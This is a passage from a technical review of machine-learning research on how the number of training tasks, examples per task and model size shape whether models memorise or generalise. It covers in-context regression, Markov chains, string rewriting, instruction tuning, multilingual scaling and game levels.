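Raventós and colleagues also tested a blurred memoriser, which replaces each training task with a cloud of similar ones. The transformer did better on new tasks, even though they chose the amount of blur that worked best on those tasks, so a lack of room to store the training tasks precisely does not fully explain the results.

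### An exact theory for a simpler network

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved a reduced version of the problem mathematically. Attention is the operation by which a transformer compares the items in its prompt. Linear attention leaves out the step that turns the comparisons into shares adding up to one, and the model in this theory has no other layers. Its prediction is essentially

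new input × Γ × average of (label × input) over the prompt,

where Γ is a d × d table of parameters. With a suitable Γ, this is a good prediction for any task in the family. Finding Γ takes a number of training prompts proportional to d², since there are about d² parameters to determine. Each prompt also has to lengthen in proportion to d, because it must reveal d coefficients.

The theory measures generalisation by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on trained ones. With plenty of long prompts and M training tasks, the gap is

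(1 − M/d) × a constant when M is below d, and zero when M is above d.

Fewer than d tasks leave some directions in coefficient space uncovered, so training gives no information about how Γ should act on them. If the labels have no noise, the constant is 1 and the gap equals the share of directions missed. With a limited number of prompts, some gap remains at d tasks, then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M as tasks are added. Lu and colleagues report that full transformers need the numbers of prompts and tasks to grow with d at the same rates.

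*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) supports this with a comparison on a related family of tasks, in which the label is a function of one weighted sum of the inputs. The comparison keeps the total at 1,200,000 prompts while raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192, so prompts per task fall from 50,000 to 6,250. The gap between trained and unseen tasks narrowed. Accuracy on unseen tasks improved both in a model with fixed features, which lost accuracy on trained tasks, and in a model that could learn its features, which lost little.

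For tasks with 8 coefficients, the linear theory puts the change at 8 tasks, but the base transformer needed more than 16,000. Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that linear attention cannot represent the memorising predictor. When there are fewer training tasks than coefficients, it fails on new tasks only because the training tasks cover too few directions. A set of 1,000 tasks covers every direction many times over, yet a transformer trained on it can still memorise the tasks. The theory therefore gives the minimum number of tasks needed for coverage, which can be far below the number at which memorising stops.

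Even this simple network can get worse at new tasks as it trains. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) calculated its loss throughout training for tasks with 10 coefficients. With 10 training tasks, the loss on new tasks rose while the training loss fell almost to zero, but with 100 training tasks, both fell. Each task came with one prompt, so using 100 tasks also meant ten times as much data, and the comparison doesn't show whether the extra tasks or the extra data made the difference.

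### Why general ability can appear and then fade

Full transformers often learn to solve unseen tasks early in training, then lose the ability as training continues. When the number of training tasks was below the threshold, the small model of Raventós and colleagues first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. With more tasks, it came closest to ridge regression later in training, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. Training loss keeps falling as the model memorises, so a developer who wants to stop at the right moment has to test on withheld tasks throughout training.

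Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the sequence as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Their formula for how strongly a model favours memorising after N training steps is

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (accuracy advantage) − (complexity disadvantage).

The accuracy advantage is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the general one's on the trained tasks. To estimate complexity, they compressed the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor must store the whole list of tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the general predictor is favoured. As N grows, the accuracy advantage outweighs the complexity term. After fitting three constants to part of their data, they closely predicted how transformers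 would behave in the rest. They tested this in linear regression, a classification task, and a task where the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one.

The formula implies that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the training time before the general ability fades, and the experiments showed the same. If there are so many tasks that the memorising and general predictors give nearly the same answers, memorising has almost no accuracy advantage, and the general ability could take indefinitely long to fade.

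Turnbull and Simon derive the same order of events without measuring complexity. They study kernel regression, which combines fixed features and tends to learn simple polynomials of the prompt before complicated ones. A rough version of ridge regression is a simple polynomial. It adds up products of three numbers from the prompt, one each from the new input, an earlier input and that earlier input's label. This polynomial depends on the average and spread of the training tasks, which even a short list of tasks can approximate. In their account, the general method becomes the memorising one as the model learns more complicated terms, which depend on finer statistics that reveal where the individual tasks lie.

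Turnbull and Simon ran experiments with up to 50,000 prompts, using 16 tasks with 5 coefficients each, and used the theory to extend the curves to 10^12 prompts. They also found that transformers memorised much later when the finer statistics were removed from the list of training tasks without changing its length. They conclude that the important property is how closely the training tasks resemble a bell curve, and that the number of tasks matters only because longer lists tend to resemble one more closely.

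*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also measures coverage instead of counting tasks. It describes diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces, or groups of directions, that the tasks come from. When these subspaces are diverse enough, a model can solve tasks that had no chance of appearing in training. It also trains faster, because it first learns what the subspaces share and then quickly learns how they differ.

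### How much data memorising takes

The accounts above say little about how many examples of each task a model can see before it specialises. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked this out for documents made of random words. Each of D topics has its own probability for each of K words, and every document draws all its words from one topic. A model that has memorised the topics identifies the document's topic and uses the stored probabilities. The general method counts the words so far and predicts each one with probability

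(number of times the word has appeared + 1) / (words so far + K).

A model learns this counting rule after an amount of data that depends on K but not on the number of topics. Memorising is slower, since it requires estimating about K numbers for every topic. For the best possible learner, the average loss above that of a perfect memoriser is about

(K − 1) / (2 × training words per topic).

With a vocabulary of 32 words, reducing that excess to 0.01 takes about 1,550 words per topic, or 12 documents of 128 words. This amount is the same however many topics there are, so doubling the topics doubles the total data a model needs before it specialises. If the total is fixed, spreading it over enough topics leaves too little data on each for the model to memorise it. Transformers followed the curves that Cagnetta and Christensen had predicted without any fitting.

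This linear growth seems to conflict with the findings of Wurgaft and colleagues, whose urn task is the same problem, because the two papers measure different quantities. Cagnetta and Christensen count distinct documents and pick the best moment of training, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues count training steps, with fresh data at each one.

Researchers disagree about whether the threshold is permanent. In Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, any flexible enough model that trains well on enough data ends up specialised. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models with long lists kept drifting slowly towards memorising in their urn task. They dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that extra training beyond the threshold only brings a model closer to the general method.

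The regression models must have failed to memorise because of the network or the way it trained, not because they lacked data. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers for up to 2 million steps, and models above the threshold were still approaching ridge regression when training ended. With 4,096 tasks, that is about 250,000 prompts per task, or about 16 billion labels in total, to learn 32,768 coefficients.

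### Competing circuits inside the network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for both kinds of limit in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Each task was a Markov chain with ten states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The model was a two-layer transformer.

Gibson and colleagues traced which parts of the network produced each behaviour. When the network generalises, its first layer records which state came before each position, and its second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. This works for any chain. When the network memorises, it condenses the whole sequence into a set of numbers, the task vector, which identifies the chain. Later parts of the network look up that chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced one chain's task vector with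 another's, the network predicted according to the second chain.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them and never learned the best general method. With between about 94 and about 7,000, it generalised at first and memorised them later. With more than about 7,000, it appears to keep generalising however long it trains.

The change at 94 chains happens because memorising takes longer as the number of chains grows, while the general circuit takes about the same time to form. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives more of the subsequent training. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of the general circuit, the number of chains at which the change happens roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of each chain, that number rose tenfold.

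The change at 7,000 seems to come from limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the largest list of tasks for which memorising still helped grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to a point. Removing one layer from the part that looks up the probabilities made that largest list ten times smaller. This fits the finding that larger regression models needed more tasks before they stopped memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues also saw more memorising in wider networks.

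The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the general phase lasted for shorter lists, and fitted a curve in which that duration becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate fit, to the share of chains the network memorised, reaches zero at about 5,000. If the capacity limit is real, it could settle the dispute about whether the general ability is permanent, because the ability would eventually fade only when the number of chains is below the limit.

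### Rewriting strings with a million examples

The regression and Markov tasks come with examples in the prompt, whereas a model that follows instructions gets a description of the task. Zhang, Wang and Charton tested a simple version of instruction following in three overlapping papers from 2024. Each instruction in their tests is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model must apply it to the first match in a given text. With the rule "an becomes op", the correct output for "banana" is "bopana".

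*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* trained six-layer transformers from scratch on 1,000,000 examples each, varying only the number of rules, and tested them on 100,000 examples with rules absent from training. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules always failed, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule, while those trained on 1,000 or more always succeeded, with a sharp change at around 400 rules.

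Accuracy did not drop again even when there were so many rules that each appeared in only a handful of examples. In the image experiments, by contrast, tasks with too few labels made the features worse. The difference is probably that the prompt states the rule in full. In Baxter's formula, this means a task's own part needs almost no examples, so almost all the data can go towards what the tasks share.

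Dividing examples unevenly among rules can erase the benefit of training on many rules. When some of 1,000 rules had many more examples than others, with the total held constant, accuracy fell steeply once too many rules had hardly any examples. With 10,000 or more rules, accuracy barely changed because enough rules were still well represented.

The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and Charton restricted the strings in the rules to particular patterns, such as letters repeated several times in a row. Models trained on one pattern never learned to handle less restricted strings, and mixing two patterns did not help. Mixing three patterns gave high accuracy with 5,000 rules in total, but 500 were too few.

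Varied examples of each rule could partly make up for a lack of rules. One test used texts in which the string to replace occurred between 1 and 20 times. With 500 rules, models trained only on texts with a single occurrence scored zero. Training on a mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 occurrences raised accuracy to 62%, and with 1,000 rules the same change raised it from 41% to 94%. The threshold therefore depends on which examples each task has, as well as how many.

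### From small models to pretrained ones

The numbers themselves do not carry over from one setting to another:

| Task family | Model | Number of tasks at the change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 8 coefficients | Linear attention (theory) | 8 |
| Linear regression, 8 coefficients | Transformer, 4 layers | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Linear regression, 8 coefficients | Transformer, 8 layers | 16,384 to 32,768 |
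| Markov chains, 10 states | Transformer, 2 layers | About 94, then about 7,000 |
| String rewriting | Transformer, 6 layers | About 400 |

All of these models started from random parameters and were trained on only one family of tasks. A large language model has already learned an enormous variety of tasks before a developer trains it further, so 100 new tasks add little to what it can do. It may generalise from a list of tasks that a fresh model would memorise. But it also has far more capacity, which made memorising easier in the small experiments. Those experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

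Zhang, Wang and Charton extended their experiment to pretrained models. Most of these can already replace strings, so they made the task harder by requiring the model to also encrypt the replacement word, shifting its letters along the alphabet. They trained the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama-2-7B on 40,000 examples. With few distinct instructions, it succeeded only when the rule did not apply and it could copy the text unchanged. With more instructions, it learned to replace and encrypt. At 9,000 instructions, dropping half the examples evenly did no harm, but dropping them unevenly reduced accuracy on new cases.

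*Only-IF* trained another pretrained model, Mistral-7B, to apply rules of algebra such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to long expressions. With the total fixed at 50,000 examples, models that saw more rules, with fewer examples of each, were more accurate on rules absent from training.

In these two cases, more tasks still worked better than more examples per task after the model had been pretrained. But both tests used a single narrow family of tasks, with rules that are easy to count. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is much less clear how to divide a language corpus into tasks. Without a way to do that, nobody can say how many tasks a pretrained model has already seen.

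## How model size changes what a model gains from more tasks

A larger model can learn more tasks at once, because each task interferes less with what the model has learned from the others. A developer who collects many more tasks may therefore need a larger model to learn them all. But the regression experiments suggested that a larger model can also memorise a small number of tasks more completely, which makes it less likely to learn a general method.

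### Why tasks interfere in a small model

Training adjusts the same parameters for every task, so an update that helps one task can undo progress on another. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this first in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It learns 32 regression tasks, some far more common in the training data than others. The tasks share a layer with room for a limited number of features, and each task has its own output layer. Once training is complete, the network has kept the features with the highest values of

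usefulness = task's share of the training data × feature's importance to the task.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and in both tasks the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's first four features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's first feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features learns four from the common task and none from the rare one, however long it trains. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature. If the rare task's share rose to 12%, that feature would rank third, and a network with room for only three features would learn it.

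Rare examples also arrive far apart. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a number of training steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, keeping the total the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch, but updates for the common tasks overwrote it before the next one. Wide networks retained enough for later batches to add to it, because they had already learned the common tasks so well that those tasks produced only weak updates.

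The same pattern appeared in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trained these models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two invented tasks: comparing two tokens according to a hidden order, and a form of addition. The examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rarer. They also solved examples withheld from training, so they had learned the rule instead of memorising the answers.

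When the total amount of data is fixed, adding tasks leaves less data for each, so a model of a given size will eventually fail to learn some of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on a task more often may solve this with fewer resources than enlarging the model, but it takes data away from the other tasks. Their experiments measured only trained tasks. The effect on unseen tasks is indirect, because the model has nothing to reuse from a training task it never learns.

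### Instruction tuning at five model sizes

An early experiment suggested that instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks stated as written instructions, could make a language model worse at unseen tasks if the model was too small. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with 137 billion parameters, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They counted each dataset as a task and grouped the datasets by type. To test the effect of size, they tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks, and withheld all tasks of three types: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions from memory, and commonsense reasoning.

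Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models on the withheld task types but made the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning 40 tasks used up the small models' entire capacity, while the large models had enough left to apply what they had learned about following instructions.

The experiment did not test this explanation. Every model trained on the same 40 tasks, so the results cannot show whether a small model would have done better with 10 tasks or with 400. A slightly different explanation is interference, meaning that updates for the 40 tasks may have overwritten abilities from pretraining that the withheld tasks needed.

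Instruction tuning can also help models with far fewer than 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues cite work by Mishra and colleagues in which a 140-million-parameter model improved on unseen tasks, although its prompts included worked examples, and the later Flan Collection found gains in small models too. If a model that small can benefit, an 8-billion-parameter model is not simply too small to hold 40 tasks. The loss in the 2021 experiment probably also depended on something else, such as the pretraining or the choice of tasks.

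### How much capacity extra languages take

Multilingual models give a more precise measure of the capacity that extra training material needs. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. Adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to make it worse at each one, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues described it with the formula

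loss = floor + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β.

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in each language. A, B and the four exponents are constants fitted to the results. With one language, the formula reduces to the usual sum of a term for parameters and a term for data. The exponent φ sets how fast the need for parameters grows with the number of languages, and ψ does the same for data per language.

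They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Quadrupling the number of languages without adding parameters raises the parameter term by about 16%. If each language keeps the same number of tokens, the data term falls by about 5%, because training on one language improves performance on others.

To multiply the number of languages by r without raising the loss, a developer can hold each term constant. That requires multiplying

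- parameters by r^(φ/α),
- tokens per language by r^(ψ/β),
- total tokens by r^(1 + ψ/β).

Under the fitted law, covering four times as many languages equally well takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters has trained on 100 billion tokens, divided evenly among 10 languages. Covering 40 languages equally well would take 1.4 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens. Each language would get about 6.9 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, and training would take about 3.8 times as much compute, mostly because of the additional data.

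These figures assume that every language gets the same amount of data and that no text repeats. They are also averages over languages that differ in how much they help one another. In a separate comparison of language pairs, those with the same script interfered with each other less, on average, than those with different scripts. A developer who adds closely related languages may therefore need less extra capacity than the law predicts.

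The law measures loss on languages that were in the training data, so it is evidence about how much capacity those languages take up, not about performance on unseen tasks. A model could have room for 40 languages and still do badly on a forty-first. The law does suggest that if tasks have a lot in common, the required model size can grow much more slowly than the number of tasks.

### When extra capacity goes into memorising

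The evidence that larger models do worse on new cases because they can memorise comes mostly from small experiments. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four transformers to add and subtract single digits, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest, with about 1,500 parameters, solved all four problems in all ten attempts. The other three, with about 5,000 to 10.6 million parameters, solved none of them, although they solved every problem they had trained on.

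There were only four withheld problems, all new examples of trained tasks. The smallest model had not learned general arithmetic, since on problems with numbers up to 19 it got no additions and fewer than 5% of subtractions right. When the training data also included 50 facts about capital cities, none of the models solved the withheld problems. The experiment shows that extra capacity can go into memorising, but it is weak evidence that small models generalise better to unseen tasks.

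More varied data can change what a model uses that capacity for. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that as the dataset grows, a model memorises more about individual texts up to a point, then less. The paper tentatively suggests that the model fills its capacity, then replaces details of single texts with patterns that apply to many. If so, a larger model needs more data before this change happens. The paper varied the number of examples, but the earlier experiments on Markov chains suggested a similar limit for tasks.

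Size does not always make the problem worse. *Facts in Stats* (2025) compares transformers with 1, 4 and 10 layers while varying the diversity of the contexts in which facts appear during training. The deeper models learned faster, but diversity affected all three in the same way. When diversity was extremely low, every model failed to recall the facts in new kinds of context.

### Game levels and network size

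Video games allow a direct test because a program can generate as many levels as an experiment needs. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game where the agent must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of each level. The goal never changes, so under the definition used here, a new level is a new example of a trained task. Even so, an agent can memorise how to finish each level, which is the same problem that tasks raise.

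They trained two networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. One network had three convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images, and the other was deeper. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so more levels meant less practice on each. The table gives the percentage of unseen levels the agents completed.

| Training levels | Three-layer network | Deeper network | Difference in percentage points |
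|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 66.6 | −0.2 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 84.8 | 12.3 |
| 2,000 | 75.6 | 90.9 | 15.3 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 95.9 | 17.5 |
| 8,000 | 84.0 | 97.3 | 13.3 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 97.8 | 10.2 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.3 | 8.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks completed more than 99% of those levels but only two-thirds of unseen ones, so the extra depth made no difference. The advantage of depth grew as the number of training levels rose to 4,000 and then shrank, partly because the deeper network was close to a perfect score while the shallower one was still improving.

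The table also shows roughly how many extra levels it takes to match a better network. The deeper network did about as well with 1,000 levels as the three-layer network did with 8,000, and with 2,000 it did slightly better than the three-layer network did with unlimited levels. A developer with 100 levels would therefore do better to collect more before changing the network. A developer using the three-layer network with 2,000 levels would gain more from switching to the deeper network than from adding any number of levels. The networks differed in design as well as depth, so these results don't isolate the effect of parameter count.

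A follow-up study, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), varied model size more cleanly. It introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did equally well on trained and unseen ones. Doubling and quadrupling the width of the deeper network, which multiplies its parameters by about 4 and 16, improved performance on unseen levels. All the agents in that comparison trained on 500 levels of each game, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of size grows with more levels.

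### Larger task pools for larger agents

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) varied model size and the number of tasks together. The agents, called AdA, act in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space. Each task combines a world (the terrain and its objects) with a game, which sets a goal and rules by which objects turn into other objects or disappear. Some rules may be hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. It gets several attempts at a task and remembers earlier ones, so its adaptation is a form of in-context learning.

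The team compared a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds × 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds × 500,000 games). They used each pool to train agents with 23-million-parameter and 75-million-parameter transformers, always for 25 billion steps. They then tested the agents on worlds and games absent from training. Agents of both sizes did better when trained on the larger pool, and those with the larger transformer improved more. The team concluded that large models are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool.

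No agent could have trained on more than a fraction of either pool. Each task that entered training ran for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps cover at most about 11 million tasks. The agents trained on the smaller pool must have seen the same worlds and games repeatedly, but seldom in the same combination. The larger pool's benefit therefore almost certainly came from its additional worlds and games rather than from the number of ways to combine them. A developer who counts only combinations could greatly overestimate how varied a collection of tasks is.

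If the larger transformer improves more with extra tasks, it may have memorised more of the small pool of tasks or made better use of the large one. The second explanation fits CoinRun better, because the deeper network did no worse than the shallower one with 100 levels. Under either explanation, model size and number of tasks complement each other, because extra tasks help a larger model more.

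Increasing model size can help less when tasks are too simple, even if there are many of them. The Adaptive Agents Team replaced the 4,000 worlds with one empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects, keeping the same number of games. This gave slightly more tasks, but increasing the transformer's size improved performance less than it did with varied terrain. The simpler room may not be the only cause, because the agents in the two conditions learned from different teachers early in training.

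More tasks may also help a large agent keep learning. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, found that a simple agent trained on several tasks did better than more elaborate designs once it had the same number of parameters. Training on more tasks also reduced plasticity loss, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn during training.

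### Working memory and parameter count

A model can also be too small for any number of tasks to help. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task mixes up the pixels in its own random way and reassigns the ten labels. To solve a new task, a model must learn from examples in its prompt which label goes with which kind of image. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of tasks.

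The first experiments used an ordinary network that sees one image at a time and no other examples of the task. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its capacity, and it never solved unseen tasks. Fitting four times as many tasks would therefore take about four times the capacity, whereas a language model needs 1.4 times the parameters for four times as many languages. The difference is plausible, since a network that sees only one scrambled image can reuse far less of what it learns between tasks than a language model can between languages.

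Transformers given labelled examples in the prompt behaved in three different ways, depending on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, they memorised each one, and extra examples in the prompt did not improve their answers. With more tasks, they used the examples to identify which training task the prompt came from. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, they learned unseen tasks from the prompt, including tasks made from a different dataset of clothing pictures.

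In these experiments a larger model made general learning possible, whereas in the regression experiments a larger model needed more tasks to learn generally. Both results can hold if the general method requires a minimum capacity. Increasing model size to that minimum can let the model learn the method, while increasing it further may mainly make memorising easier. The small regression transformer presumably already had enough capacity, because it could match the best general method.

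Adding tasks also made training harder. Kirsch and colleagues found that the loss often stayed almost flat for tens of thousands of steps before it suddenly dropped, and that this plateau lasted longer with more tasks. Some models with a very large number of tasks had not left the plateau when training stopped after 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the plateau. Using the same assignment of labels for part of every batch removed it, apparently because the model could memorise that assignment first and build on it. A short trial can therefore make the extra tasks look useless when the model just needs more training.

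Parameter count turned out to be a poor guide to how well a model learned new tasks. A better one was its working memory, or state: the amount of information it can carry forward from the examples it has read. In a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, the state is a summary of fixed size. A transformer keeps a record of every item at every layer, so its state grows roughly as

size of each record × number of layers × length of the prompt.

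Different types of network learned about equally well when their state size was the same, even if their parameter counts were very different. After training on versions of MNIST and seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing, the transformer classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time, compared with 28% for an LSTM, a common recurrent network.

In the AdA experiments, lengthening a transformer's memory from 600 to 4,200 steps, while keeping it at 23 million parameters, improved its performance on unseen tasks, particularly the harder ones. More memory may therefore be a better use of compute than more parameters when a model has to learn a task from examples or repeated attempts. However, longer prompts take more compute to process, and a model that gets only a short written instruction has much less to keep in memory.

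## Instruction tuning: tasks, examples and parameters compared

In 2022 and 2023, researchers for the first time varied all three quantities in language models: the number of tasks, the examples per task and the model size. Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, and have largely replaced hand-built collections of tasks with questions and answers written by other models. The experiments are still the most direct comparison of the three quantities for language tasks, because most later studies vary the number of questions within a few kinds of task.

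### Super-NaturalInstructions

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. Each task has a written definition, a few worked examples and, on average, about 3,100 labelled examples. The tasks fall into 76 types, such as classification and text rewriting.

Super-NaturalInstructions tested generalisation by withholding 12 whole task types, which contain 119 English tasks. It also dropped every training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training. It then trained T5, a family of language models from Google, to answer a new input after reading the task's definition and two worked examples.

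Answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how much of its wording an answer shares with a reference answer. Before instruction tuning, the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 30.2, only slightly more than the 28.5 obtained by copying the answer from a worked example. After tuning, it scored 62.0. A model of the same size trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3, a rough estimate of the best possible score.

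Wang and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, the number of examples per task and the model size, one at a time. Scores on unseen tasks rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Scores also rose log-linearly with model size. Extra examples stopped helping at 64 per task.

That last result is strong, because the sweep added data at every step and so favoured extra examples. It also makes the result for tasks more convincing. Adding tasks added data too, but if more data from the same tasks does nothing, the extra data alone cannot explain the gain from adding tasks. This argument has a gap, because 64 examples per task might not be enough when there are fewer tasks. Baxter's formula suggests they would not be, because each task must then supply more of the examples needed to learn what the tasks have in common.

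A likely reason why 64 are enough is that the prompt already defines the task, as it did in the string-rewriting experiments.

### Six times the tasks for four times the parameters

In the sweeps, training on about six times as many tasks also almost made up for having about a quarter of the parameters. T5-large, with about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while T5-3B, with 3 billion, scored 48.4 after training on 128.

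With the same number of examples per task, instruction tuning takes about 1.5 times as much compute for the smaller model, because it has six times the data and a quarter of the parameters. Running the smaller model afterwards takes about a quarter as much compute. However, the developer has to build 629 more tasks, and each task in this collection went through four to six rounds of review on average.

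Adding tasks becomes a less effective substitute for adding parameters as models get larger. T5-3B scored 54.3 with all 757 tasks, a gain of about 2.3 points for each doubling from 128 tasks. Going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters added 7.7 points. If each further doubling of tasks added the same 2.3 points, T5-3B would need about 7,700 tasks to match the 11-billion-parameter model.

Every T5 model had already trained on a large amount of text, and the larger ones had learned more from it. The exchange rate therefore compares extra tasks with both the greater capacity of a bigger model and its pretraining. We can infer little from it about enlarging a model that starts from random parameters.

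### Does size matter less with a thousand tasks?

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), by contrast, concluded in *ZeroPrompt* that model size has less effect when the number of tasks is very large. They combined 80 public Chinese-language datasets with more than 1,000 from their company's products, where a typical task is to detect a promise of a refund. They raised the number of these production tasks in training from 20 to 800 and tested models on production tasks absent from training. With 800 tasks, a model of 0.4 billion parameters did nearly as well as one of 12 billion, which takes 30 times as much compute to train.

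Wang and colleagues wrote that their results contradict this, since larger models kept improving even with 757 tasks. But the two studies tested different things. Most of the unseen tasks in ZeroPrompt belonged to the same few types as the training tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues withheld whole types of task from training.

With enough training tasks, larger ZeroPrompt models also had little room to improve on smaller ones. On the ten production test tasks for which Xu and colleagues give individual results, the three model sizes scored between 87.3% and 89.4% after training on 800 other tasks, while models trained directly on each test task averaged about 90%. In Super-NaturalInstructions, even the largest model was 12 points below the estimated best score. Size probably matters less once extra tasks have brought a small model close to the best achievable score. Xu and colleagues restrict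 their conclusion to test tasks that resemble the training tasks.

ZeroPrompt also contains the clearest matched-budget comparison of this period. For classification tasks, the table's figures for examples per task are per class.

| Parameters | 100 tasks × 128 examples | 80 tasks × 1,280 examples | 800 tasks × 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
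| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The last two columns use the same total number of examples. At every size, models trained on ten times as many tasks, with a tenth as many examples per task, scored higher. The gain shrank as model size grew, from 4.8 points for the smallest model to 3.0 for the middle one and 0.7 for the largest, though the ceiling may again have hidden part of the largest model's gain.

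The table also shows how much varying only the number of tasks can exaggerate their value, since adding tasks also adds data. Going from 100 tasks to 800 raised the smallest model's score by 16.8 points. Using the same amount of extra data for more examples of 80 tasks raised it by 12.0, so most of the apparent benefit of adding tasks came from the extra data.

ZeroPrompt's result disagrees with the finding that adding examples stops helping beyond 64 per task. ZeroPrompt used only 80 tasks in that comparison, and its prompts did not include worked examples with a full definition. Either difference could explain why its models needed more examples of each task, but no experiment has tested them separately.

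### Trained tasks, new tasks and new kinds of task

Iyer and colleagues tested how adding training tasks affected scores at each of their three degrees of novelty. They tuned OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and every set included the trained tasks used for testing. With more tasks, scores improved on new tasks from trained categories and on categories absent from training, but stayed about the same on trained tasks.

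Every model in this sweep trained for 4,000 steps, so adding tasks meant less training on each existing one. Longer training therefore cannot explain the gain on unseen tasks, although models with more tasks did see more varied data. At this size, the extra tasks improved generalisation without noticeably reducing performance on the trained tasks.

Adding categories gave a less clear result. Iyer and colleagues started with the 4 largest categories and went up to all 93. As they added categories, scores on unseen tasks rose when the prompt contained only an instruction, but tended to fall when it included five worked examples. Even the narrowest training set was large, with 673 tasks in its 4 categories.

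They also varied a cap on how heavily training could draw on any one dataset. A cap of 128 did almost as well as one of 4,096, and having no cap was worst on average. The cap sets each task's share of training and need not limit how many different examples the model sees, so this result doesn't necessarily show that a task needs few examples. The safer reading is that large datasets should not crowd out small ones.

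In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks and model size together. They trained five sizes of T5, up to 11 billion parameters, on random subsets of 8 to 1,836 tasks. They included the same eight tasks in every subset to track performance on them as others were added. For unseen tasks they used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects.

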